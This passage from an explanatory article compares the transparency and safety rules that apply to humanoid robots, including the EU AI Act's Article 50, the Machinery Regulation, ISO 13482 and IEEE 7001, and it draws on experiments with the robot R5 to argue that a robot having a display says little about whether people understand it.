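The Digital Omnibus has made it less clear whether some humanoids must identify themselves. It lists the few articles of the AI Act that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50 isn't among them. Read literally, this would exempt some humanoids because their AI is also critical to safety. But the guidelines treat the transparency duties as separate from the Act's risk classes, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*. A regulator might also decide that the model that talks is a different AI system from the one that keeps the robot's arm away from people. Lawmakers probably didn't intend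 the exemption, but the wording is open to dispute.

### ISO 13482 and humanoids

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside industry. It deals mainly with physical hazards and how to reduce them. ISO published it in 2014 for personal care robots and later began revising it to cover service robots more broadly. Another ISO project, 25785-1, concerns industrial robots that must actively balance, including walking humanoids.

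Sárosi found that safety standards for humanoids lag behind the technology. This matters for transparency as well as for preventing injuries, because people readily interpret humanoids' movements as human body language.

A working group called HRI4Humanoids wants to standardise this social behaviour. According to its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the group aims to develop terminology and technical specifications for personal distance, touch, eye movement, pointing, gesture and posture, sound, and timing. The work is at an early stage, and the group is still asking experts for advice, including whether they agree with ISO's definition of a humanoid.

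Digit 5 would be a good test for such a standard. If every humanoid knelt in the same way before cutting its power, people could learn what the posture means, much as drivers learn to recognise brake lights. However, a standard can't ensure that people learn this.

### Disclosure, comprehension or safe conduct?

These rules serve different purposes, so evidence that supports one may say little about another.

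| Rule | Does it bind makers? | Main concern | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth principle | No | Disclosure | Telling children what a robot lacks |
| IEEE 7001 | No | Disclosure | R5 with and without a display or voice |
| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | From 20 January 2027 | Comprehension, for operators | Asking people to explain or predict a robot's behaviour |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | Disclosure | Introducing a robot to children as a machine |
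| ISO 13482 | No | Safe conduct | Measurements of force, speed and distance |

The R5 experiments suggest that disclosure can help, but they show that a feature's presence is a poor measure of understanding. People who saw the display varied widely in how well they understood R5, and an assessor who only noted that the robot had a display would grade it the same for all of them. A live display doesn't clearly fit any of the user levels in Winfield and colleagues' list, even though there is better evidence for it than for an interactive manual.

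The word "comprehensible" in the Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring what researchers measure, which is how well people understand a robot, but the regulation sets no minimum level of understanding. People understood R5 only partly even with its display, and a maker and an inspector could easily disagree about whether that is enough.

A technical standard could settle this with a prediction test like the one suggested for R5, and require new operators to predict the robot's behaviour correctly, say, nine times out of ten. Such a test would cost more than checking for a button. Its result would also depend on who took part, so a care-home robot would need testing with residents as well as staff. The same test would work for bystanders, though the regulation's duty to explain planned actions doesn't cover them.
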